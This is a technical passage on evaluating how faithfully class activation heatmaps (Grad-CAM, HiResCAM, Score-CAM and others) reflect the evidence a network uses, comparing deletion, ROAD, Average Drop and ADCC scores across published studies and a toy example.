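The main objection to both scores is that the altered images look unlike anything in the training data, which is also a problem for Score-CAM's masked images. When the probability falls, the deletion curve doesn't show whether the network lost the evidence it used or was disrupted by a black patch with sharp edges.

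Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco tested for this with a simpler version of deletion. They removed the brightest 20% of pixels in one step and measured the change in the class score for "polyp". As a control, they removed an equal area chosen at random, 20 times per image. Random removal also lowered the class score, so a fall after removing the highlighted pixels was not enough to show that those pixels mattered more than others.

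Researchers have tried to reduce the problem by changing what replaces the missing pixels, retraining the network, or replacing the pixels more carefully.

#### Mean and blurred fill

The easiest remedy is a less disruptive fill. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco used the average color of ImageNet images, which is less extreme than black. They warn that the edges of the filled area can still be unnatural input for the network.

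A blurred copy of the image has softer edges and keeps the local color, but it may also keep some of the evidence the network uses. A network that recognizes a diseased leaf by its yellow color could still do so after heavy blurring. Stronger blur removes more evidence but looks less natural, so the score depends on the blur strength, which has no correct value.

#### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The test computes a heatmap for every training and test image, sets the pixels that are brightest in the heatmap to a fixed value, and trains a new network on the altered training images. The new network has seen such alterations during training, so they should not confuse it. If its accuracy on the altered test images is low, the removed pixels probably contained information it needed. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*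 (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), several explanation methods did little better than random rankings on this test.

ROAR takes a lot of computation because it requires training a new network for every method and every share of pixels removed. Comparing four methods and a random control at five shares means training 25 networks, even without repeat runs.

A more basic problem is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. The toy train network gets 6 of its 7 points from the tracks. If a faithful heatmap led the tester to remove the tracks from every image, a retrained network could learn to recognize trains by their windows. Its accuracy might stay high, and the faithful heatmap would then score badly. ROAR measures whether the remaining pixels are enough to predict the label, even if the original network didn't use them.

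The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a heatmap outlines birds accurately, removing the pixels it scores highest leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognize the silhouette.

#### Filling holes from their surroundings

Rong and colleagues (2022) designed ROAD ("remove and debias") to make the shape of the deleted region harder to detect, without having to retrain the network. It uses noisy linear imputation, which sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbors and then adds a little random noise. If a pixel's neighbors are missing too, their values depend on one another, so the program solves for them together.

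For example, suppose a row of pixels has the values 10, missing, missing and 40. If each missing pixel must equal the mean of its two neighbors, the missing values are 20 and 30. The fill changes smoothly across the gap, so there is no sharp edge. The extra computation is solving one system of linear equations for each altered image, which takes far less work than training a network.

ROAD can remove either the most or the least highlighted pixels first. If one method looks better than another in both orders, the result is less likely to come from the way the test alters the images. Removing the least highlighted pixels first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, as long as both use the same fill.

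The fill is least convincing for large holes, which class activation maps usually produce. Interpolating across several cells of a 7×7 grid replaces the object with a smooth blur. Such blurs are less jarring than black patches but still rare in ordinary photographs, so ROAD reduces the problem without eliminating it.

### How the fill changed a comparison on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of fill matters. They scored several explanation methods on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The test set contained 116 scans. They removed parts of each scan in steps of 5% and repeated the deletion test with four ways of removing them:

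- "black" and "white" fills, with values far outside the range found in the test scans
- the lowest intensity in each scan
- attention masking, which leaves the removed patches out of the network's calculations altogether.

The table gives the deletion scores for random order and four of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM are methods for transformers, the type of network in this study.

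| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues concluded that the ranking of methods depends on the fill. However, first place switched only between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, whose scores were never more than 0.010 apart and had overlapping confidence intervals, so their order may be noise.

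Each method's margin over random order is more informative. With black fill, the best method beat random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat it by 0.176 and HiResCAM by 0.095. Random removal also scored much lower with black fill than with attention masking, which suggests that black patches disrupted the network wherever they fell. That disruption hid most of the differences between the methods.

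The results also depended on how much of the curve was scored. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied at 0.336 over the full curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout led by 0.110 to 0.117 over the first 30% of the removal steps.

These scores are weak evidence of how Grad-CAM and HiResCAM compare on convolutional networks, because the MRI network is a Vision Transformer, which divides each image into patches and relates them through attention. HiResCAM's guarantee for linear heads doesn't cover this architecture. The network was also right on only 57% of the test scans, although a faithful heatmap should show what even a weak network uses.

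A transformer can leave a patch out of its calculations by masking attention, but a convolutional filter needs a number at every position it covers. Testing a convolutional network therefore requires filling the deleted pixels with something, and it's safest to repeat the test with several fills to see whether the conclusion holds.

### Two convolutional networks with random controls

Two studies report deletion and insertion scores, with random controls, for very similar small convolutional networks. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trained a network to recognize 38 hand signs. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trained one to recognize healthy and diseased crops, mostly from photographs of leaves. The sign-language network's head combines average pooling with max pooling and adds hidden layers, so HiResCAM's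 proof doesn't apply to it and testing is necessary.

| Order of pixels | Signs: deletion | Signs: insertion | Leaves: deletion | Leaves: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | 0.225 | 0.902 |

On the sign-language network, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ clearly beat random order on both scores, and Grad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM++. Ahmed and Syfullah think this is because Grad-CAM's maps cover the whole hand, while Grad-CAM++ marks mainly the fingers. If so, this is an exception to the tendency for sharper maps to do better on deletion.

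They also say the result confirms that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on. The result supports the claim that the network uses the hand, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM correctly marks which parts of the hand matter. Any map that covered the hand, even an outline drawn by a person, would probably beat random order. Comparing each heatmap with a plain blob over the hand would be a harder test.

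The leaf results are much weaker. On insertion, Grad-CAM beat random order by only 0.030 and Grad-CAM++ by only 0.023. Mandal and colleagues used 200 images for the heatmaps but only 50 for the random control, so even this small lead is uncertain. On deletion, both methods did much worse than random.

Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so removing one region leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere. They consider insertion more informative for such images. This redundancy could explain why the heatmaps failed to beat random order on deletion, but it doesn't fully explain why random order did so much better.

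The scores for random pixel order suggest that the sign and leaf studies used different fills for deletion and insertion. With the same fill, removing a random half of the pixels produces the same kind of image as restoring a random half, so random order should score about the same on both tests. It did in the MRI study with attention masking (0.512 for deletion and 0.505 for insertion), but it scored 0.211 and 0.605 on the signs, and 0.225 and 0.902 on the leaves. These gaps are too large to be chance. Both papers mention only a blurred baseline, but the researchers most likely used it for insertion and a fixed color for deletion.

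If so, random deletion would have scattered small holes over the whole leaf, much like noise, which the leaf network handles badly. In a separate test, Mandal and colleagues added noise at five levels of severity, and accuracy fell from 99.57% on clean images to 67.33% at the third level and 20.16% at the fifth. With blur, accuracy stayed above 90% through the fourth level. Random deletion may have scored low because it damaged texture everywhere, while deletion guided by the heatmaps removed one connected area and left the rest of the leaf intact.

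A fairer control would remove areas of the same shape and size as those the heatmap removes. The tester could shuffle the cells of the heatmap's grid before enlarging it, or use a heatmap from a different image. On the leaf network, such a control would show whether the poor deletion scores came from the heatmaps or from the original control. On the sign-language network, the scattered holes probably made random order harder to beat, which strengthens the evidence that the network uses the hand.

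### When overlap and deletion disagree

A heatmap can overlap the object well without getting a good deletion score. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) compared Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM with a new method on a ConvNeXt-Base network. The new method projects the final channels back to the image and combines them using the classifier's weights to produce pixel-level maps.

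On photographs of birds, Shu's method had by far the best deletion score but the lowest mean IoU with the bird's outline. Its deletion score was 0.164 (lower is better), compared with 0.426 for Score-CAM. Its mean IoU was 0.319, compared with 0.345 for Grad-CAM++, 0.401 for Grad-CAM and 0.576 for Score-CAM.

Shu's explanation is that the network relies on small, distinctive parts of the bird, which would give even a faithful map a low IoU.

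However, the result doesn't show that Score-CAM is unusually unfaithful. Of the other two class activation maps, one scored 0.409, slightly better than Score-CAM, and the other scored 0.489, which is worse. Score-CAM's deletion score looks bad only next to Shu's method, whose finer maps may have an advantage. The leaf study suggests that removing pixels in a fine pattern can damage the image more than removing one smooth area. Shu reports no random control, so it isn't clear how much of the method's lead comes from this extra damage.

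In the colonoscopy study, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco also concluded that a heatmap's agreement with the polyp's outline and its response to deletion are not interchangeable. Among 172 images that the network scored at least 0.90 for "polyp", the heatmap's peak fell outside the polyp in 50.6% of cases with Grad-CAM, 5.8% with HiResCAM and 4.1% with Eigen-CAM. Eigen-CAM ignores the class score, so its good result can't come from tracking the evidence for "polyp". Polyps probably produce strong activations whether or not the network uses them.

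If a map overlaps the object well but does no better on deletion than a suitable control, the network may be using something else, or the object may contain so much redundant evidence that removing part of it changes little. If the overlap is poor but the map beats the control on deletion, the network may rely on the background or on a small part of the object, and the energy share can help tell which.

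### Deletion scores for coarse maps

A deletion score that clearly beats a suitable control shows that the highlighted area as a whole matters more to the network than other areas of similar size and shape. *Look at the Variance!* notes that the first pixels removed influence the score most. In a coarse class activation map, these pixels lie in one or a few bright patches. Such a score can be enough to tell whether a classifier depends mainly on the lungs or on a marker in the corner of an X-ray.

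A low deletion score doesn't show that every bright location matters. If a map puts one unused cell first and ranks the rest correctly, every drop in the curve comes one step late. On a grid of $N$ cells, this adds at most $1/N$ to the deletion score. In the running example, the score rises by 1/4, from 0.21 to 0.46. The limit is about 0.02 on a 7×7 grid and 0.005 on a 14×14 grid.

The sign-language network's maps had a 14×14 grid, so ranking six cells the network did not use above all the others would change the deletion score by about 0.029, the gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. A map could therefore have one or two completely false hot spots and still score nearly the same as a perfect map. Averaging over 200 images makes such errors even harder to see.

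Some errors in a heatmap don't affect its score. If a map gives an unused cell 90% of full brightness but ranks every used cell above it, the test removes that cell only after all the used ones, too late to change the score. A reader would still see a bright patch and assume that the network had used it.

Zeroing only the suspicious cells in the feature maps is still a better test of a single location than removing the patch from the image. Anyone who does remove the patch should repeat the test with several fills, and with holes of the same shape elsewhere in the image, to see how much of the change in the score comes from the damage itself.

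## Scoring a heatmap by showing only the highlighted part

A tester can multiply the image by the heatmap once, instead of deleting pixels step by step, and measure how much of the network's confidence remains. The multiplication darkens the parts of the image where the heatmap is dim. Chattopadhyay and colleagues based two scores on this idea when they introduced Grad-CAM++. They wanted to test faithfulness using the network itself instead of human judgments or overlap with a bounding box.

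### Average Drop and Increase in Confidence

Write $y_i$ for the probability that the network gives the class on the full image $i$, and $o_i$ for the probability on the image multiplied by its heatmap. Over $N$ images, the two scores are

$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,y_i-o_i)}{y_i},\qquad \text{Increase in Confidence}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\,o_i>y_i\,].$$

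If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop is 50%. If it rises, the drop counts as zero, so gains on some images can't offset losses on others. A lower Average Drop is better. Increase in Confidence is the percentage of images on which the probability rises, which can happen when the mask hides something distracting. A higher value is better.

Average Drop measures relative losses, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.45. Increase in Confidence does not depend on the size of the change, so a rise from 0.900 to 0.901 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.9.

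The denominator of Average Drop matters when comparing papers. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* prints the formula with $o_i$ there instead of $y_i$, which would make a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 a drop of 700% instead of 87.5%. This is probably a misprint, because the paper later subtracts the drop from 1 and uses the result in a formula that requires a value between 0 and 1.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM on VGG-16 for photographs, and on a network that recognizes sports in videos.

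| Test set | Average Drop: Grad-CAM | Average Drop: Grad-CAM++ | Increase in Confidence: Grad-CAM | Increase in Confidence: Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 46.56 | 36.84 | 13.42 | 17.05 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 28.54 | 19.53 | 21.43 | 18.96 |
| 3,000 Sports-1M videos | 95.26 | 59.79 | 0.84 | 6.68 |

On 70.72% of the ImageNet images, confidence fell less with Grad-CAM++ than with Grad-CAM. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that their maps were more faithful, and said that the PASCAL VOC results supported this. But Grad-CAM had the better Increase in Confidence on PASCAL VOC, possibly because its photographs often show several kinds of object. A narrower map hides more of the other objects, which can raise the probability of the chosen class, but that probability falls more when the map also hides part of the object itself.

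### Why false heat goes unpunished

In the running example, HiResCAM's heatmap is the same as Grad-CAM's except that the unused bottom-right cell is blank. The calculation here uses the class score in place of the probability, and assumes that multiplying the image by a heatmap multiplies each cell's activations by the heatmap's value at that cell. With either heatmap, the top-left cell still adds 8 to the score and the top-right cell, at half brightness, adds 2 instead of 4. The score falls from 12 to 10, a drop of 16.7%.

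| Heatmap | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Score after masking | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 16.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 9.33 | 22.2% |
| Score-CAM | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 8.07 | 32.7% |
| All ones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 0% |

Revealing a cell that the network ignores doesn't change the output, so Average Drop can't distinguish the faithful heatmap from the one with a false hot spot. A map of all ones gets the best possible score because it leaves the image unchanged, even though it doesn't show which parts of the image the network used.

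Average Drop penalizes HiResCAM for being accurate. HiResCAM's heatmap shows the top-right cell at half brightness because that cell contributes half as much as the top-left one, but using the heatmap as a mask also halves the cell's activation. Taking the square root of every heatmap value would raise 0.5 to 0.71 and cut the drop to 9.8% without changing the ranking of the cells. A method can therefore improve its Average Drop just by brightening its maps.

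Increase in Confidence is more informative when part of the image counts against the class. If the head's weight for $A_1$ at the bottom right were −1 instead of 0, the full score would be 8. Grad-CAM's heatmap would then be 1 in every cell except the blank bottom-left one, so masking with it would leave the score at 8. Masking with HiResCAM's heatmap would hide the bottom-right cell and raise the score to 10. Both maps would have a drop of zero, but only HiResCAM's would count as an increase.

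Cai also reports the drop in confidence when the network is given the image multiplied by one minus the heatmap, which removes the highlighted parts. A larger drop is better. This doesn't solve the problem either. In the original running example, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both leave a score of 2, a drop of 83.3%. A map of ones removes the whole image and gets a perfect 100%.

Cai's results on VGG-16, whose head treats positions differently, may reflect the same bias. HiResCAM had a higher Average Drop than Grad-CAM (25.07 vs. 22.67), but its heatmaps were slightly dimmer on average (27.9% of full brightness vs. 30.1%). The extra drop may come from showing the network less of the image.

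### A fake heatmap on 50,000 images

In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) tested how well a useless map could score. Their Fake-CAM is 1 everywhere except for one blank pixel in the top-left corner, whatever the image, class or network. They compared it with real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and six networks (VGG-16, three ResNets and two ResNeXts). The table gives the results for VGG-16, with the deletion and insertion scores as percentages.

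| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Increase in Confidence (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |

Fake-CAM's Average Drop was below 0.4 on every network. Its Increase in Confidence ranged from 42% to 48%, about what we would expect from a trivial change to the image. Blanking one corner pixel raises or lowers the probability slightly, and any increase counts as a success. An Increase in Confidence of 40% or more is therefore no evidence that a heatmap has hidden anything distracting.

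Poppi and colleagues say that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both scores for all six networks, but in their own results Score-CAM had a higher Increase in Confidence on ResNet-101 (47.93 compared with 43.98) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70 compared with 42.43). Increase in Confidence is still a poor measure, since Fake-CAM's useless maps scored close to those of the best method.

Fake-CAM does poorly on deletion, where lower scores are better. Its score of 32.87 on VGG-16 is about three times as high as Grad-CAM's. On insertion, however, Fake-CAM beat Grad-CAM by 16 points on the same network. Almost all of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied, so its insertion score depends on the arbitrary order in which the code breaks ties. Grad-CAM beat Fake-CAM on insertion by 6 to 14 points on the other five networks, which suggests that something was wrong with its VGG-16 maps.

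Average Drop does detect some bad maps. Cai included a control that gives each channel a random weight between −1 and 1. On ResNet-50, its Average Drop was 67.35, compared with 13.84 for Grad-CAM and 14.27 for Grad-CAM++. A high Average Drop can therefore show that a map hides much of what the network needs, but a map with a low one may still highlight areas the network doesn't use.

### Whether the score favors Score-CAM

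Among the real methods that Poppi and colleagues tested, Score-CAM had the best Average Drop and the best Increase in Confidence on all six networks. The test may favor Score-CAM, because the method gives more weight to masks that preserve the network's output. Score-CAM weights each channel by the network's output when the image is multiplied by that channel's mask, and Average Drop scores the finished heatmap by the network's output when the image is multiplied by the heatmap.

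The running example shows that this is not guaranteed. Score-CAM has the largest drop in the table above because its softmax nearly erases the top-right cell. But the drop shrinks to 0.6% in the versions that take their weights from probabilities instead of class scores, even though those maps barely depend on the class.

Score-CAM's maps also tend to reveal more of the image. On the five ResNet and ResNeXt networks, their average brightness was 42% to 47%, nearly twice that of Grad-CAM's maps. On VGG-16, however, Score-CAM's maps were dimmer than Grad-CAM++'s (20% compared with 26%) but still had the lower Average Drop, so brightness can't account for all of Score-CAM's lead.

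Deletion is a fairer check because it depends only on the order of the pixels and begins by removing the brightest ones. Score-CAM had the best deletion score of the real methods on four of the six networks, so its good results do not come only from a test that resembles its own procedure. Its lead was smaller than on Average Drop, however. On ResNet-50, Score-CAM's Average Drop was a third lower than Grad-CAM++'s (8.61 against 12.82), but its deletion score was only about 5% lower (13.33 against 14.10).

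A more recent comparison, in *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026), separates the two kinds of test more clearly. The paper's method combines Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. It first blanks the dimmest 10% of pixels in the Grad-CAM map, then multiplies the image by each of the two maps and runs the network on both results. It adds the maps together, weighting each by its output minus the output for a black image. Finally, it merges this sum with the Score-CAM map, staying closer to the larger value where the sum and the map agree and closer to their mean where they differ. The table gives the results for 2,000 ImageNet validation images.

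| Method | ResNet50: Average Drop | ResNet50: Increase in Confidence | ResNet50: deletion | VGG16: Average Drop | VGG16: Increase in Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32 | 30.15 | 18.23 | 16.88 | 37.20 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 23.60 | 27.25 | 20.94 | 21.10 | 32.25 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13 | 32.85 | 21.13 | 16.00 | 39.85 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25 | 42.25 | 19.26 | 11.49 | 43.10 |

On ResNet50, Score-CAM and Fusion-CAM clearly beat Grad-CAM on the two scores that resemble how they set their weights, but Grad-CAM had the best deletion score of the four. (Fusion-CAM had the best insertion score, which also depends on showing the network part of the image.)

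Dekdegue and colleagues describe the low Average Drop as a sign of greater faithfulness, but their own breakdown of the method suggests it may come from showing more of the image. Adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps, with no cleaning or weighting, already reduced the Average Drop to 17.96, below that of either map alone. The sum keeps whatever either map highlights, so it is likely to hide less of what the network uses. The study doesn't report how bright the combined maps are, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from showing more of the image and how much from finding better evidence.

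### One method, four different results

Four studies report the Average Drop for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16 networks and ImageNet. Their results differ so much that the ranking of the two methods depends on the study.

| Study | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 46.56 | 36.84 |
| Poppi and colleagues | 66.42 | 32.88 |
| Cai | 22.67 | 22.44 |
| Dekdegue and colleagues | 16.88 | 21.10 |

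Grad-CAM is far behind in one study, level in another and ahead in a third. Each study used thousands of images, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The studies also differ in method. For example, Cai maps the class that the network predicts, while Dekdegue and colleagues map the correct class. Cai also takes gradients of the class score plus the log probability, instead of the class score alone.

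The choice of layer may matter even more. Cai's figures in the table come from maps of the rectified activations, just before pooling. When Cai mapped the output of the last convolution instead, Grad-CAM++'s Average Drop on VGG-16 rose from 22.44 to 67.26. The two layers are almost adjacent, but only the convolution's output can be negative. Negative activations can cancel positive ones in the weighted sum, and the final ReLU then leaves those cells blank. Poppi and colleagues say they mapped the last convolutional layer, which may explain why their Grad-CAM result is close to the 72.39 Cai got with random channel weights on VGG-16.

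Average Drop results for the same method can differ more between two papers than the results for two methods differ within one paper. An Average Drop is hard to interpret without knowing which layer, class and output the researchers used.

### Combining three scores

To penalize maps like Fake-CAM, Poppi and colleagues combined Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the average brightness of the heatmap, so a lower value is better. (They define it as the sum of the heatmap's values, but their percentages make sense only if they divide this sum by the number of pixels.) Coherency measures whether a method gives the same map again when it explains the image multiplied by its first map:

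$$\text{Coherency}=\frac{1+r}{2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the first map and the second. Coherency runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The combined score, Average DCC or ADCC, is the harmonic mean of the three, written as fractions and arranged so that higher is always better:

$$\text{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}.$$

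A harmonic mean is low if any of its components is close to zero. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no drop, but its complexity is 100%, so its ADCC is almost zero.

In the running example, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM have the same drop and nearly equal coherency, at 0.986 and 0.983. Their complexity differs, at 0.625 for Grad-CAM and 0.375 for HiResCAM, so the ADCC is 0.61 for Grad-CAM and 0.79 for HiResCAM. ADCC correctly ranks HiResCAM higher, but only because the false hot spot makes Grad-CAM's heatmap brighter. Complexity doesn't measure whether the network used a highlighted cell. A method that marked only the top-left cell and left out the other third of the evidence would have an ADCC of 0.78, almost the same as HiResCAM's.

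Coherency is a questionable goal too. A method that ignores the image, such as Fake-CAM or one that always highlights the same corner, is perfectly coherent. A faithful map may change after masking if the network starts relying on something else.

The results on real networks depend on how ADCC trades these properties against each other.

| Network and method | Average Drop | Coherency | Complexity | ADCC |
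|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 82.80 | 22.24 | 75.27 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 8.61 | 98.12 | 42.05 | 78.14 |
| ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM | 28.06 | 82.72 | 25.57 | 76.09 |
| ResNeXt-50, Score-CAM | 7.20 | 98.00 | 46.86 | 75.38 |

Score-CAM had the highest ADCC on VGG-16 and the ResNets, and Grad-CAM had the highest on the two ResNeXts. On ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM beat Score-CAM by less than a point because its smaller maps slightly outweighed a drop in confidence four times as large. The weighting of ADCC's three components isn't derived from faithfulness, and a different weighting could reverse the order.

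### A half-strength map that fools ADCC

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* shows that a map can get a good ADCC score without containing any information. Its HalfCAM is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel of 0 and one of 1. Those two pixels presumably keep the map unchanged when the code rescales it to the range 0 to 1. Multiplying the image by this map produces a dimmer or lower-contrast copy, which a network can often still recognize.

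This works because HalfCAM's coherency is 1, since the map never changes, and its complexity is 0.5. Its ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1), or 0.75, if the network's confidence didn't fall at all, and 0.73 with an Average Drop of 10%. Score-CAM's ADCC in Poppi and colleagues' study ranged from 0.75 to 0.82, so a featureless map can score close to one of the best methods. Cai reports ADCC differences as small as 0.13 points out of 100 between Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM on ResNet-50, which mean little when a featureless map can score so high.

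The paper compared an almost all-ones map, a map of random pixels and HalfCAM with real methods. It used 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks: ResNet18, VGG11, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer Swin-Tiny. HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of the real methods.

The proposed replacement, ARCC, keeps coherency and complexity but swaps Average Drop for a score from ROAD, the deletion test that fills holes from their surroundings. The test removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the most highlighted and once starting with the least highlighted. The score is the confidence left in the second case minus the confidence left in the first, averaged over the four steps. The order of HalfCAM's tied pixels is arbitrary, so the difference is small and lowers the harmonic mean. All three trivial maps got low scores on both ROAD and ARCC.

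A simplified version of ROAD, which sets one, two and three cells to zero instead of filling them in, also gives the methods different scores in the running example. HiResCAM scores 0.78. Grad-CAM scores 0.56 or 0.11, depending on which of its two tied cells is set to zero first. With these values, ARCC is 0.77 for HiResCAM and 0.55 or 0.24 for Grad-CAM.

ARCC is sensitive to brightness, while ROAD is not. In the paper's example, raising every value of one Grad-CAM++ heatmap to the power of 1/8, which strongly brightens dim areas, left the ROAD score at 0.71 but lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63. But ARCC, like complexity, gives higher scores to small maps, even if the network used most of the image. It also needs a rule for negative values, because ROAD falls below zero when removing the least highlighted pixels does more damage than removing the most highlighted ones, and a harmonic mean then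 has no sensible interpretation. If coherency were 1, complexity 0.5 and ROAD −0.5, the formula would give an impossible score of 3.

### Testing the scores on shapes with known evidence

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* compares the scores themselves on images for which the correct heatmap is known. The six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. Each shape has a random color, size, rotation and position, and is placed on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same set of backgrounds, so the background doesn't predict the class. The test backgrounds differ from the training ones.

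The same four types of network reached about 99% accuracy on the test images. The paper treated the shape's pixels as the correct map and measured how closely each heatmap matched it using cosine similarity, which compares the patterns of two maps regardless of their overall brightness. The heatmaps came from five class activation methods and five other explanation methods. A good score should be high when the similarity is high, so the paper ranked the scores by how strongly they correlated with this similarity.

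ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop had the lowest. The paper repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds that lets researchers remove a part such as the beak and see how the network's output changes. Average Drop again came last, but ARCC and ROAD were about equal. ARCC's advantage on the shapes dataset may therefore be partly due to the very small objects deliberately included there, because ARCC rewards small maps and the correct maps for those objects are small.

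The shape test assumes that a network with 99% accuracy on these images uses the shape and nothing else. Because the backgrounds are unrelated to the class, a network can only reach 99% by using the shape, which rules out the most common kind of shortcut. But the network may not use every pixel of the shape, and the rest of the image may still affect the score.

A network could tell a square from a circle from one corner alone. Suppose a faithful map evenly highlights only the quarter of the shape that the network uses. Its cosine similarity with the full shape is $\sqrt{1/4}$, or 0.5. A map that evenly highlights the whole shape and an equal area of background scores $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71, although most of its heat is on pixels that the network doesn't use. The shape test can therefore give the less faithful map a higher score, just as overlap with object outlines can.

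To tell an empty circle from a filled one, a network has to use the pixels inside the outline, which are background. If the correct map includes only the drawn line, a heatmap scores worse for highlighting those pixels, even though the network used them. The pixels just outside the line matter too, because a filter detects an edge by the contrast between its two sides.

The scenes also contain many round and angular things that could raise or lower a class score. At 99% accuracy, these rarely change the network's answer, but a confident network's class scores can change a lot while its answer stays the same. A faithful map of the class score would show these effects, and the test would count them as mistakes.

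Two tests could check these assumptions. Placing the same shape on many backgrounds and recording how much the class score varies would show how much the network relies on the background. Erasing one corner or side at a time would show which parts of the shape it uses. Without such tests, the dataset measures localization on images that lack the usual shortcuts. This comes closer to measuring faithfulness than overlap on ordinary photographs does, but it is still not a measure of faithfulness.

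Average Drop's poor result is still credible because it doesn't rest on this dataset alone. FunnyBirds, which checks heatmaps partly against the effect of removing parts of the bird, also ranked Average Drop last, and Fake-CAM shows why without assuming anything about what the network uses. The case for ARCC over ROAD is weaker because it depends on the shapes and on a preference for small maps, even though a faithful map can be large.
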